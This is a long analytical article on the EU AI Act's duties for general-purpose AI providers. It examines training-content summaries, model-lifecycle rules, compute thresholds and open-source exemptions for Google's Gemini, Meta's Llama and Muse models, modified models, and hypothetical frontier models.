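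Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. On BrowseComp, which tests difficult web searches, the score rose from 59.2% to 85.9%. On MMMU-Pro, a test of understanding images and text together, it slipped from 81.0% to 80.5%. Large gains in reasoning and tool use with no gain in image understanding would fit a round of reinforcement learning on the same underlying model. If so, the two count as the same model under the Commission's lifecycle rule. But Google doesn't say whether any extra training used new data.

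Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini Robotics-ER 2 (2026) describes a model for robots that is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and trained on additional datasets. A model "based on" another can therefore have different training data.

Google uses the phrase even more loosely in its summary for Gemma 4 (2026), its family of downloadable models. It states that each later family member is based on Gemma 4. But the five models it names are different sizes, such as 12B and 31B, and none is simply called Gemma 4, so it is unclear what the later members are based on. Google may have reused the sentence from the Gemini summary without much thought, which is a reason not to read it as a precise statement about pre-training runs in either document.

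"Family" is also imprecise. The paper *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) used it for a group that included both Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models.

### Are the Flash models part of Gemini 3 Pro?

Google sells its Flash models as faster and cheaper alternatives to Pro. They are presumably smaller, although Google doesn't disclose their sizes. Fine-tuning doesn't normally shrink a model, so Google must have used some other method to make Gemini 3 Flash. In its summary, Google says only that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro.

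The most likely method is distillation. When Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024, it said it had trained the model by distillation from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It may have done the same for Gemini 3, but that is an inference.

In distillation, the smaller model has its own parameters. The developer runs text through the larger model, records its answers or the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and trains the smaller model to reproduce them. Some developers do this on a modest set of examples after ordinary pre-training, while others do it on trillions of words throughout pre-training.

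The European Commission's guidelines support either answer on whether a model distilled from another is a new model. The Commission reads "model" broadly, partly because of distillation, so a provider could argue that distilling Flash from Pro is just further development of Pro.

The case for treating Flash as a new model is stronger. If Google trained Flash from scratch on a vast dataset, that fits the Commission's description of a large pre-training run, whether the training targets came from web pages or from Gemini 3 Pro. The Commission's template also treats distillation as training on the outputs of "another AI model", which implies two models. The Commission also leaves the larger model's training out of the smaller model's computation total, which would be odd if they were the same model.

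Google's treatment of Gemma 4 supports the same conclusion. Google says it used the Gemini 3 family to generate synthetic data for Gemma 4, but it declares that Gemma 4 is not a modification of a prior model and publishes a separate summary for it. So Google doesn't consider training on Gemini's outputs enough to bring a model into the Gemini 3 Pro family. Flash would need a closer link to Pro, such as inherited parameters, and Google hasn't described one.

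The best reading is that a distilled model with its own large pre-training run is a new model, but a model made by compressing an existing model's parameters is not. On that reading, Gemini 3 Flash is probably a separate model. It would need its own technical documentation, but it could share a summary with Gemini 3 Pro.

### Can one summary be accurate for all of them?

Models can share a summary only if its content would be identical for each, so each of Google's answers must be true of Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and every model in between.

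Many of Google's answers are so general that two models with quite different training data could both fit them. Google describes its public datasets and the websites it crawled by the same four sectors: educational, government, legal and research. It names no dataset or domain, although the template requires a list of the most-crawled domains. Such a list would be much more likely to differ between models.

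The answer on synthetic data is harder to apply to the whole family. Google says it relied on "the externally available Gemini 3 family of models". This makes sense for Gemini 3.1 Pro, since Gemini 3 Pro was already on sale. But no Gemini 3 model was publicly available when Google trained Gemini 3 Pro. Google may mean that early versions of Gemini 3 Pro rated its answers during training, which the template also counts as synthetic data. Or it may be describing only the later models, in which case the answer is wrong for Gemini 3 Pro.

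The template calls for the date when the provider last collected training data. Google instead gives Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cut-off and adds that it "may periodically update models after this date". A developer can collect user ratings or generate new exercises long after the knowledge cut-off. Google gives no date for the later models, and only one EU release date, November 2025, although the template calls for the release date of every model or version covered.

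The family also includes the image generators Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, while Gemini 3 Pro produces only text. A shared summary could still be accurate, since the template covers what went into a model and Gemini 3 Pro also trained on images. But training a model to generate images may require many more of them, or different ones, with detailed captions. An illustrator can't tell from the July document whether Google added such data. If it did, it should have published a short summary of the addition with a link to the original.

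### Which releases the summary covers

A shared summary must name every model it covers, but Google's list of family members starts with "such as", so it may be incomplete. The dates below come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index and show when Google published or last updated each card. The last column shows how AIAL classified each release in December 2026.

| Release | Date of model card | Named in Google's summary | AIAL's classification |
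|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Yes | Summary found |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 20 November 2025 | Yes | Not listed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | Yes | Not listed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Yes | Not listed |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 26 February 2026 | Yes | Not listed |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 March 2026 | Yes | Summary missing |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 15 April 2026 | Yes | Not listed |
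| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Yes | Not listed |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | 30 June 2026 | No | Not listed |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July 2026 | No | Summary missing |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | No | Summary missing |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | No | Summary missing |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | No | Not listed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | No | Not listed |

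AIAL and Google disagree about Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The lab seems more likely to have made a mistake than to regard it as a separate model that needs its own summary. If it did, it should probably have listed Gemini 3 Flash too, since Google names both models in the same sentence. AIAL also calls its analysis preliminary and writes the name as "Gemini Flash 3.1 Lite", so it may have missed the match.

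Google has a stronger case with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, which all came out after the July summary and aren't named in it. Its best defence is that they are versions of a model it has already covered. In that case, unless the new data is materially significant, an update might not be due until 2 January 2027, six months after the July summary. But that defence works only if the new releases share a pre-training run with Gemini 3 Pro. If Google distilled any of them in a separate large training run, that model's summary was due on the day of release.

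Of the 46 models on AIAL's list of missing summaries, 14 are Google's. They include Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber and Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which is a clear candidate for a supplementary summary because of its additional datasets.

### Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". Two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in a second post. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) carries a Reuters report that this release was worldwide. The September announcement wouldn't count as placing the model on the EU market, but giving even a few European customers early access could have counted.

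Google published a model card on the day of the general release. No training-content summary for Gemini 4 is known. By December, AIAL had found 80 summaries, none of them for Gemini 4, but it had not listed a Gemini 4 summary as missing.

Gemini 4 is probably a new model, though the name alone doesn't prove it. It came out 11 months after Gemini 3 Pro, and Google treated the previous change of whole number as the start of a new model.

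The July summary is not enough for Gemini 4. If Google carried out a new pre-training run, it had to publish a new summary by 13 October at the latest. If it built Gemini 4 from Gemini 3 Pro, it could update the existing summary, but it would have to add Gemini 4's name, because readers would not expect a document about "the Gemini 3 Pro family" to cover Gemini 4.

### Is a family summary a good idea?

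A single summary for the family avoids repetition, whereas readers of OpenAI's nearly identical documents have to compare them line by line to find the few differences. Some information also applies at company level, so there is little point in repeating it for each release. For example, website owners can use a setting called Google-Extended to stop Google from training Gemini models on pages it crawls from their sites.

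Google is also more open than OpenAI about how its models are related. It names seven later models and the one they are based on. OpenAI extends its answers to later releases without naming them, so outsiders have to guess whether GPT-5.6 Sol belongs with GPT-5.5. Even if "based on" is vague, a regulator or researcher can test Google's claim and hold the company to it.

Because one summary covers the whole family, readers can't see what changed between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out six months after Gemini 3 Pro, but the summary doesn't distinguish their training data. The references can also be circular. To trace Gemma 4's synthetic data, a reader must turn to the Gemini 3 summary, where Google says that synthetic data for the Gemini 3 family came from the Gemini 3 family.

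Most of the summary's weaknesses have little to do with the family format. The AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) assessment found that Google's Gemma summary, which is nearly identical to the Gemini one, lost marks mainly for general answers where the template calls for detail. The Gemma summary's section on public datasets scored 0% for usefulness. The lab grades summaries on qualities such as clarity, completeness and accessibility, using the method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). By December, it had given the Gemini 3 summary a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. Nvidia's summary for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family earned a B and a C+, so a summary covering a whole family can score higher than Google's.

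Google could fix much of this by adding one table to the same document, with each release's name, EU release date, parent model and any added data. The Commission requires most of that information, and Google must already have it.

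## Meta: from Llama to Muse Spark, and Llama models changed by others

Meta let anyone download the weights (the trained parameters) of its Llama models, so other companies can change a Llama model and release the result, which may make them providers with their own duties under the Act. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their GPT and Gemini models private. In April 2026, Meta moved to a new line of models, Muse, which began as a closed product.

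### Llama 4 and the EU market

Llama 4 has a deadline of 2 August 2027 if it reached the EU market in time to count as an earlier model. Meta released it in April 2025, which suggests that it did, but Meta's terms make this less certain. They grant no rights in the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Both models released that April, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal.

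Meta had taken this position before. RightsTech's *Meta won’t release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page shows that the multimodal models in Llama 3.2 and 3.3 came with the same restriction as Llama 4, although The Decoder, a technology news site, described the Llama 4 exclusion as new. The Decoder also reported that Meta attributed the exclusion to uncertainty about the AI Act.

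The exclusion applies to companies based in the EU, which may not build a multimodal Llama model into a product. According to Meta, a company based elsewhere may do so and sell the product in the EU. Its European customers may use the product, and its staff in an EU office may help develop it.

A developer counts as its model's provider in the EU if it lets customers from outside the EU sell products there that contain the model. Meta is therefore the provider of Llama 4, and the model reached the EU market no later than the first product containing it did.

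That almost certainly happened before August 2025, since companies had nearly four months to do it and large cloud services host Llama models. If it didn't, Llama 4 is not an earlier model and Meta's duties began on the day the model reached the market. Meta will have to state that date in its training-content summary. AIAL lists no summary for any Llama model and does not count one as missing, which is consistent with the 2027 deadline.

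### What the open-source exemption lifts

Under the exemption, a provider does not have to appoint an authorised representative or prepare two of the four Article 53 documents, those for the authorities and for companies building on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a training-content summary.

The European Commission gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models can contribute to research and economic growth, and a provider that publishes its model's weights, architecture and instructions for use has already made the model fairly transparent. The published information must be good enough to work with and cover at least the model's inputs, outputs, abilities and limitations, and the technical means of building the model into a product.

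The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission says only that an open licence is not enough to excuse the provider of such a model, but the rule makes sense because weights do not show how a developer tested its model for dangerous abilities or what it found, whereas the technical documentation has to include evaluation results. A developer also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the authorities have more reason to want those results.

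The Llama family falls on both sides of this line. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold for presumed systemic risk. A licence could exempt it only if Meta successfully contested that presumption.

Llama 4 seems to be below the threshold, so its licence matters. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that Scout and Maverick each use 17 billion parameters per token, and that Meta trained Scout on 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on 22 trillion. At roughly six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 4.1 × 10^24 operations for Scout and 2.2 × 10^24 for Maverick. These estimates leave out any computation Meta used to generate training data, but both are well below the threshold.

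### Does Llama's licence qualify?

A licence that withholds any of the required rights, to access, use, modify or redistribute the model, loses the exemption.

| The Commission's condition | Meta's terms for Llama 4 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No extra licence above a certain number of users | Companies with more than 700 million monthly active users must seek separate terms | No |
| Access without unfair discrimination, for example by country of origin | No rights in multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU | No |
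| Limits on use only for serious risks, and in proportion to them | No use in the operation of critical infrastructure, among other bans | Doubtful |
| Credit to the original developer is allowed | Products must display "Built with Llama" | Probably |
| Free use apart from credit and similar terms | Any distributed model trained on Llama's output must have a name that starts with "Llama" | Doubtful |

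The threshold on user numbers is enough to disqualify the licence, because the Commission gives that very restriction as an example. The Commission looks at the rights the licence grants, not at how many companies lose them, so it would not help Meta to argue that the threshold affects only a handful of companies worldwide.

Meta's ban on use in critical infrastructure is harder to judge. The Commission accepts safety terms that are proportionate and based on objective criteria, and concern about power grids is reasonable. But the ban covers every operator, including those with official certification, and applies equally to controlling a grid and helping with minor parts of its operation.

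Meta doesn't really claim otherwise. On its FAQ page, it answers the question of whether Llama models are open source by calling the licence "bespoke commercial". Meta must therefore prepare all four Article 53 documents for Llama 4 by August 2027. The exemption would have spared it only two of them. It would also have spared Meta from appointing a representative, but that matters little because Meta has an Irish subsidiary. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* already makes that subsidiary the contracting party for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

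Meta has since released a model whose licence should qualify for the exemption. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse, came out in August under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no threshold on user numbers. By the same rule of thumb, Meta would have had to train it on about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. That is unlikely for a model meant to run on people's own computers, so Muse Glimmer can probably use the exemption.

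### Muse Spark: a new model and a closed one

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. At launch, it powered Meta's AI assistant, and only selected partners could access it through an API. Kahn (2026) notes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that this made it less accessible than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Because access was restricted in this way, the open-source exemption did not apply.

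Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, Meta could have claimed the 2027 deadline for earlier models only if it had made Muse Spark by training an existing Llama model further. Kahn reports that Meta instead spent nine months rebuilding its AI technology "from the ground up", including model design and data selection. A model with a new architecture would normally need a new pre-training run. In its summary for Muse Spark, Meta also enters "N/A" in the field for models that the new model was made from. Meta's duties for Muse Spark therefore began on 8 April.

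Meta also said that it could now match the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. This does not show that Muse Spark is below the systemic-risk threshold, because Meta may have used the computation it saved to make the model better.

### The summary for Muse Spark

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark is marked "V2" and dated "7/8/26", and it gives the EU release date as "4/8/26". Meta put the month first, so the model came out on 8 April and the summary dates from 8 July, three months later. Most Europeans would read the dates as 4 August and 7 August.

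Nobody outside Meta seems to know when the first version appeared. AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) assessment notes that an earlier version is implied but missing. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* page has a section for these summaries but gives no publication dates. Meta may have published the first version on time in April, or up to three months late. It could settle this by republishing the old file.

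According to the summary, the training data runs to June 2026, two months after the release. Meta must therefore have continued training the model, or a later version of it, on new data. This would also explain why Meta answers "yes" to using people's interactions with the model, while OpenAI answers "no". Meta also used data from Facebook and Instagram.

On most other points, Meta reveals even less than OpenAI. Under public datasets, OpenAI names Common Crawl, while Meta names no dataset and mentions public posts from its own platforms. When asked which websites it crawls most and how it respects copyright opt-outs, Meta refers readers to a page about its web crawlers. It attributes its synthetic data to "a collection of generative AI models" without naming any.

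Meta also reports images and video together, as more than 10 trillion tokens, though the Commission asks for separate figures and measures video in hours, so a film company can't compare Meta's figure with OpenAI's. The AI Accountability Lab gave the document a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. It scored the answers on user data highly but gave those on synthetic data a zero for usefulness.

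### Later Muse models

Meta has published separate summaries for some of its later models. The *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the image model Muse Image is dated 6 July 2026, one day before the model's EU release. This is the clearest sign that Meta has a working process for new models. The last column of the table below follows AIAL's lists of December 2026.

| Release | Date | Own summary |
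|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Yes |
| Muse Image | 7 July 2026 | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Yes |
| Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2 | By September 2026 | None found |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | None found |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | None found |
| Muse Wonder | By October 2026 | None found |

AIAL does not list the last four rows as missing summaries either, so it may simply not have looked at them yet.

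The numbered versions of Muse Spark may well count as one model under the lifecycle rule. If so, Meta could add them to the July summary, which names only "Muse Spark", and might have until January 2027 to do so.

Muse Wonder is more likely to need its own summary. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) describes it as a more advanced system that Meta intends to keep proprietary. When Meta launched Muse Spark, it said it would use that model to test its methods before training larger ones, which suggests that each larger model gets its own pre-training run. In that case, Muse Wonder's summary was due on the day Meta released the model in the EU, if Meta has released it there.

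Meta went back to publishing weights with Muse Spark Open. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* had reported in September that Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2, so Muse Spark Open is probably that model with some changes. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training before releasing it.

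The exemption is unlikely to help Meta here, whatever the licence. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. Training such a model on about 40 trillion tokens takes 10^25 operations. In the July summary, Meta reports more than 10 trillion tokens each for text, for images and video, and for audio. If Muse Spark Open was trained once on all of that data, this took at least 7.6 × 10^24 operations, not counting reinforcement learning or generating synthetic data. It would not take much more to cross the threshold. Meta's extra safety training would not take the model out of the category.

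### Meta's refusal to sign the Code of Practice

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act requires.

The second complaint is partly justified, since the Code is much more detailed than the Act, but a company that finds one of the Code's measures excessive can meet the duty in another way. Refusing to sign probably leaves Meta with more legal uncertainty, because it now has to persuade the AI Office that its own measures are adequate.

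The European Commission expects a company in Meta's position to report those measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The AI Office may also ask the company more often for details of changes to a model after release and for access to test the model.

By July 2026, Meta had still not signed the Code for models. In its summaries for both Muse Spark and Muse Image, it answers "No" when asked whether it has signed. That same month it signed a different code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presents this as a continuation of Meta's existing work on labels and doesn't mention the Code for models. Meta evidently doesn't object to EU codes as such, but signing this one doesn't show that its models comply with Articles 53 and 55.

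### When another company becomes the provider

Anyone who downloads a Llama model can train it further. The European Commission treats this person or company, called a downstream modifier, as the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

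For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold is a third of 3.8 × 10^25, or about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A modifier would have to train the whole model on more than 5 trillion further tokens to reach it. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, already a large project for most businesses, takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the threshold.

If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much computation the original developer used, and cannot estimate it, the Commission takes a third of one of its general thresholds instead of a third of the original figure.

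| Original model | Original training (operations) | The modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.1 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^23 |
| Model with systemic risk | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Any other general-purpose model | Unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 |

The fallback figures can be much stricter. A company that knew nothing about the training of Llama 3.1 405B would become a provider at about a quarter of the true threshold. This should rarely happen with Llama, because Meta has published the size of the model and its training data. It is more likely with closed models, but customers usually fine-tune those through the developer's API and never hold the weights. The Commission regards control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who made a modification, so the original developer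 may count as having made it.

The Commission chose a relative threshold so that large and small models would get equal treatment. Training a bigger model on the same amount of data takes more computation, and the threshold rises accordingly. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the threshold at first, and more as companies put more computation into them.

However, computation is a poor measure of some changes. A company can undo much of a model's safety training with a small amount of fine-tuning, which could greatly increase the model's risk while using far less than a third of the original computation. Such a change would meet the Commission's underlying test, a significant change in systemic risk, but not the numerical threshold, which companies will naturally rely on. The guidelines also don't settle what happens when several companies modify a model in turn and each stays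 below the threshold.

A modifier that becomes a provider has limited duties. Its documentation needs to describe only the modification, and its copyright policy and training-content summary need to cover only the data it used. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU. The open-source exemption probably doesn't cover a modified Llama model, because Meta requires anyone who distributes one to pass on the Llama licence.

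If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the safety duties for the whole resulting model, not only the modification, since nobody can sensibly test a modification apart from the model it is in.

### Which deadline applies to a modified Llama model?

Suppose a company trains Llama 3.1 405B with another 1.5 × 10^25 operations and releases the result in the EU in December 2026. Meta has until August 2027 to document the original model. Does the other company also have until then to document its modified version?

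In *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (1 July 2025), published about two weeks before the guidelines came out, the law firm Simmons & Simmons urged the Commission to extend the 2027 deadline to every modified version of an earlier model. The firm called it "farcical" to impose duties on someone who adjusts a few parameters when none apply to the model as a whole. It also warned that any line between small and large modifications would be arbitrary, and that the burden would fall on small businesses and discourage them from using AI.

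The guidelines instead dealt with most of this by setting a one-third threshold. It is somewhat arbitrary, but it is easy to apply and so high that almost no small business will reach it. A company that adjusts a few parameters has no model duties.

Two of Simmons & Simmons's arguments still hold. First, a description of changes to a model makes little sense without a description of the original. A modifier can explain what it did to Llama 3.1 405B, but the authorities may have no official file from Meta to compare it with until August 2027. This is inconvenient, though less so for Llama than for most models, because the weights are public and the modifier can test the original itself. Second, the firm feared that private claimants could sue a modifier from August 2025 while the original provider was still protected. That remains possible, but only for the few companies above the threshold.

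The Commission did not adopt the firm's proposal. The December release would most likely have to comply from its first day. If the modification is large enough to make the company the provider of a modified model, that model first reached the market in December 2026, long after the cut-off for the transition. The lifecycle rule doesn't apply to the company's work, because it covers only work by or for the original provider.

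The result is uneven, because Meta could have claimed the 2027 deadline if it had put the same training into Llama 3.1 405B itself and released the new version in December. But the other company has little need of extra time. Its best argument would be that it, too, is building on a model whose records are incomplete, but its duties cover only its own work, which it did long after the rules were known.

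### Microsoft's modified DeepSeek model

Few companies have published a summary for a modified version of someone else's model. Microsoft did so for MAI-DS-R1, which it made from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The *MAI-DS-R1* model card says Microsoft wanted the model to respond on topics the original blocked, and to be safer, without losing its reasoning ability.

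Microsoft (2025) dated the summary 10 December 2025 and gave the model's release date as April 2025. The summary describes only the data Microsoft added, which is the scope the Commission intends for a modifier. That data consists of 110,000 examples on safety and refusals from a public dataset called Tulu 3 SFT and about 350,000 multilingual examples that Microsoft developed itself.

Microsoft almost certainly didn't need to publish it. DeepSeek trained the base of R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold for a modifier is about 1.1 × 10^24. Even if each of Microsoft's 460,000 examples were 10,000 tokens long, one pass through them would take about a thousandth of the threshold. And if Microsoft were a provider, it would probably have until August 2027, because the model came out in April 2025.

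The document has obvious gaps as an example for others to follow. It never mentions DeepSeek, so readers have to find the model card to learn which model Microsoft modified. It gives no date for the EU release. It states that text is not part of the training data, but then describes nearly half a million text examples under "Other". Microsoft's later *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) does name the two models behind that release and give its EU release date.

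Rights holders would have learned very little about MAI-DS-R1 even from a better summary. Nearly everything the model learned came from DeepSeek's training data, which Microsoft would not have to describe even if it were a provider. If DeepSeek-R1 is an earlier model, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to publish a summary of that data. A publisher who wants to know whether its articles were used to train MAI-DS-R1 has to wait for DeepSeek's summary.

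## Safety duties for a new frontier model before and after release

Safety duties for a new frontier model begin before its developer starts training it, and some continue after it withdraws the model. Suppose a developer decides on 11 January 2027 to train a model called Osprey. The developer starts the large pre-training run in March, releases the model in the EU in October and withdraws it in 2030. Osprey shares no pre-training run with an earlier model, so the transition rules do not apply.

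### Estimating computation and notifying the Commission

The developer must estimate the computation for Osprey's training before the large pre-training run begins. The European Commission considers this feasible because developers plan such runs and reserve hardware in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Osprey's developer had this estimate when it approved the project, so it must notify the Commission by 25 January, more than a month before training starts.

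The Commission suggests two ways to make the estimate. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reach. Or it can work from the model's design, for example by using the rule of thumb that each parameter requires six operations per token. By that rule, a model with 200 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens needs 3.6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training. The developer must then work out what other computation to add.

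| Work related to Osprey | Operations | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Large pre-training run | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training a separate model to score Osprey's answers | 5 × 10^23 | No |
| Safety evaluations | 1 × 10^24 | No |
| Training the larger model that generated the synthetic data | 8 × 10^25 | No |

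The total is 5.0 × 10^25, five times the threshold. In its notification, the developer must give this total to two significant figures and explain the calculation.

The count depends heavily on how a developer reuses older models. If Osprey started from an older model's parameters, or merged the parameters of several, the computation used to train those parameters would count. Distillation from an older model would add much less, because only the computation used to generate that model's private answers would count.

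If the developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and impose a fine. The safety duties then date from when the model met the threshold, even if the Commission found out later. Osprey would pass 10^25 operations less than a third of the way through pre-training, months before anyone could buy it.

### A model that crosses the threshold after release

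Another developer releases a smaller model, Wren, in the EU in February 2027. The developer estimates the training computation at 8 × 10^24 operations, so it does not notify the Commission. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

In September, the developer approves another 3 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, which will bring Wren's total to 1.1 × 10^25. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of that decision, even though Wren will not cross the threshold until two-thirds of the new training is done.

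The European Commission counts later training towards the total and expects providers to keep monitoring it throughout a model's lifecycle. The developer might object that Recital 111 describes the total as computation meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", and Wren has been on sale since February. The Commission's reading makes more sense, since a developer could otherwise release a half-trained model and finish training it afterwards without reaching the threshold.

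Once Wren crosses the threshold, the whole model has systemic risk, including the February version if it is still on sale. If Wren is open-source, its developer also loses the exemption from preparing two of the Article 53 documents.

The developer could contest the category with a fair chance of success, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold and Wren exceeds it by only 10%. If the Commission agreed, the developer would still have to notify it again after any substantial change in the facts, such as another large round of training.

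Suppose instead that Wren was released in June 2025 and its developer added the extra training in December 2026. The original 8 × 10^24 operations would still count. But on the Commission's reading of the transition rules, the developer would apparently have until 2 August 2027 to notify the Commission and assess the risks, so it could sell the stronger version for about eight months before doing either.

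That result is hard to justify, because a provider does not need extra time to report a new round of training. The European Commission calls notification one of the more straightforward duties. A cautious developer would notify immediately, since this takes little effort and avoids a dispute over whether the transition applies.

### Models still in development

It is unclear how far the Act applies to a model before release. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads this as excluding pre-training and the later training that improves the base model, until the developer first deploys the resulting model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

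Other parts of the Act imply that duties begin earlier. Article 52 requires providers to give notice as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold. Under recital 114, providers should manage risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission treats as starting at pre-training. According to the legal research service Lexis+, the Commission accepts in a question-and-answer paper that some duties relate to development, including documenting training and reducing the sources of systemic risk.

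The two sides are easier to reconcile if the duties depend on whether the developer deploys the model. If Osprey's developer abandoned it in July 2027 before anyone had used it, Article 2(8) would be a strong defence against a fine for not assessing its risks. If the developer releases Osprey in October, it must have a risk assessment and a record of the training, and it could produce these properly only by starting during development. Most of the duties would then become enforceable at release, but the developer would need to start work on them earlier.

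The duty to notify under Article 52 probably applies during training, despite the general exclusion in Article 2(8), because notification would have little purpose if a provider could wait until release. If the Commission tried to penalise a developer under the other duties for its conduct during training, the developer would have a serious argument against the penalty, because neither recitals nor guidelines can override Article 2(8).

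### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a model themselves before selling it. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). A developer might also keep its most capable model in-house permanently.

The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the market. In-house use is closer to "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for one's own use in the EU. But the Act's definition of that term and its scope clause both apply it only to systems. Pistillo argues that this gap is small, because a model usually needs tools and an interface to do useful work in a company, and these make it part of a system. Recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market once its provider puts that system into service.

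The same recital exempts purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines go further and treat internal use that fails either condition as placing the model on the market. The recital does not say that the duties apply in every other case. The guidelines' reading also fits poorly with the Act's definition of placing on the market, which requires someone to supply the model for distribution or use on the EU market.

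Under the Commission's rule, Osprey's developer could use the model before release to summarise staff meetings without taking on any model duties. Using it to rank job applicants in the EU would bring those duties, because it affects the applicants' rights. The most important and most difficult case is using Osprey to write code and generate training data for the developer's next commercial model. The AI Office could call this use essential if the next model depended on it. The developer could reply that Osprey only sped up work its engineers would have done anyway.

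The Act also exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, because the Act treats product-oriented research separately. He compares it with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale laboratory work under controlled conditions from research to develop a product. Osprey would not qualify, since its developer always meant to sell it.

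Pistillo still calls the coverage of internal use an open question. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is outside the Act. The question became pressing that autumn, when incidents at AI labs gave the rules their first enforcement test, according to Euronews (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission's position is sensible policy, because an unreleased model can be more dangerous than any on sale, but it is among the less secure parts of the guidelines.

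### Assessing the risks before release

Article 55 requires providers of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure. The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

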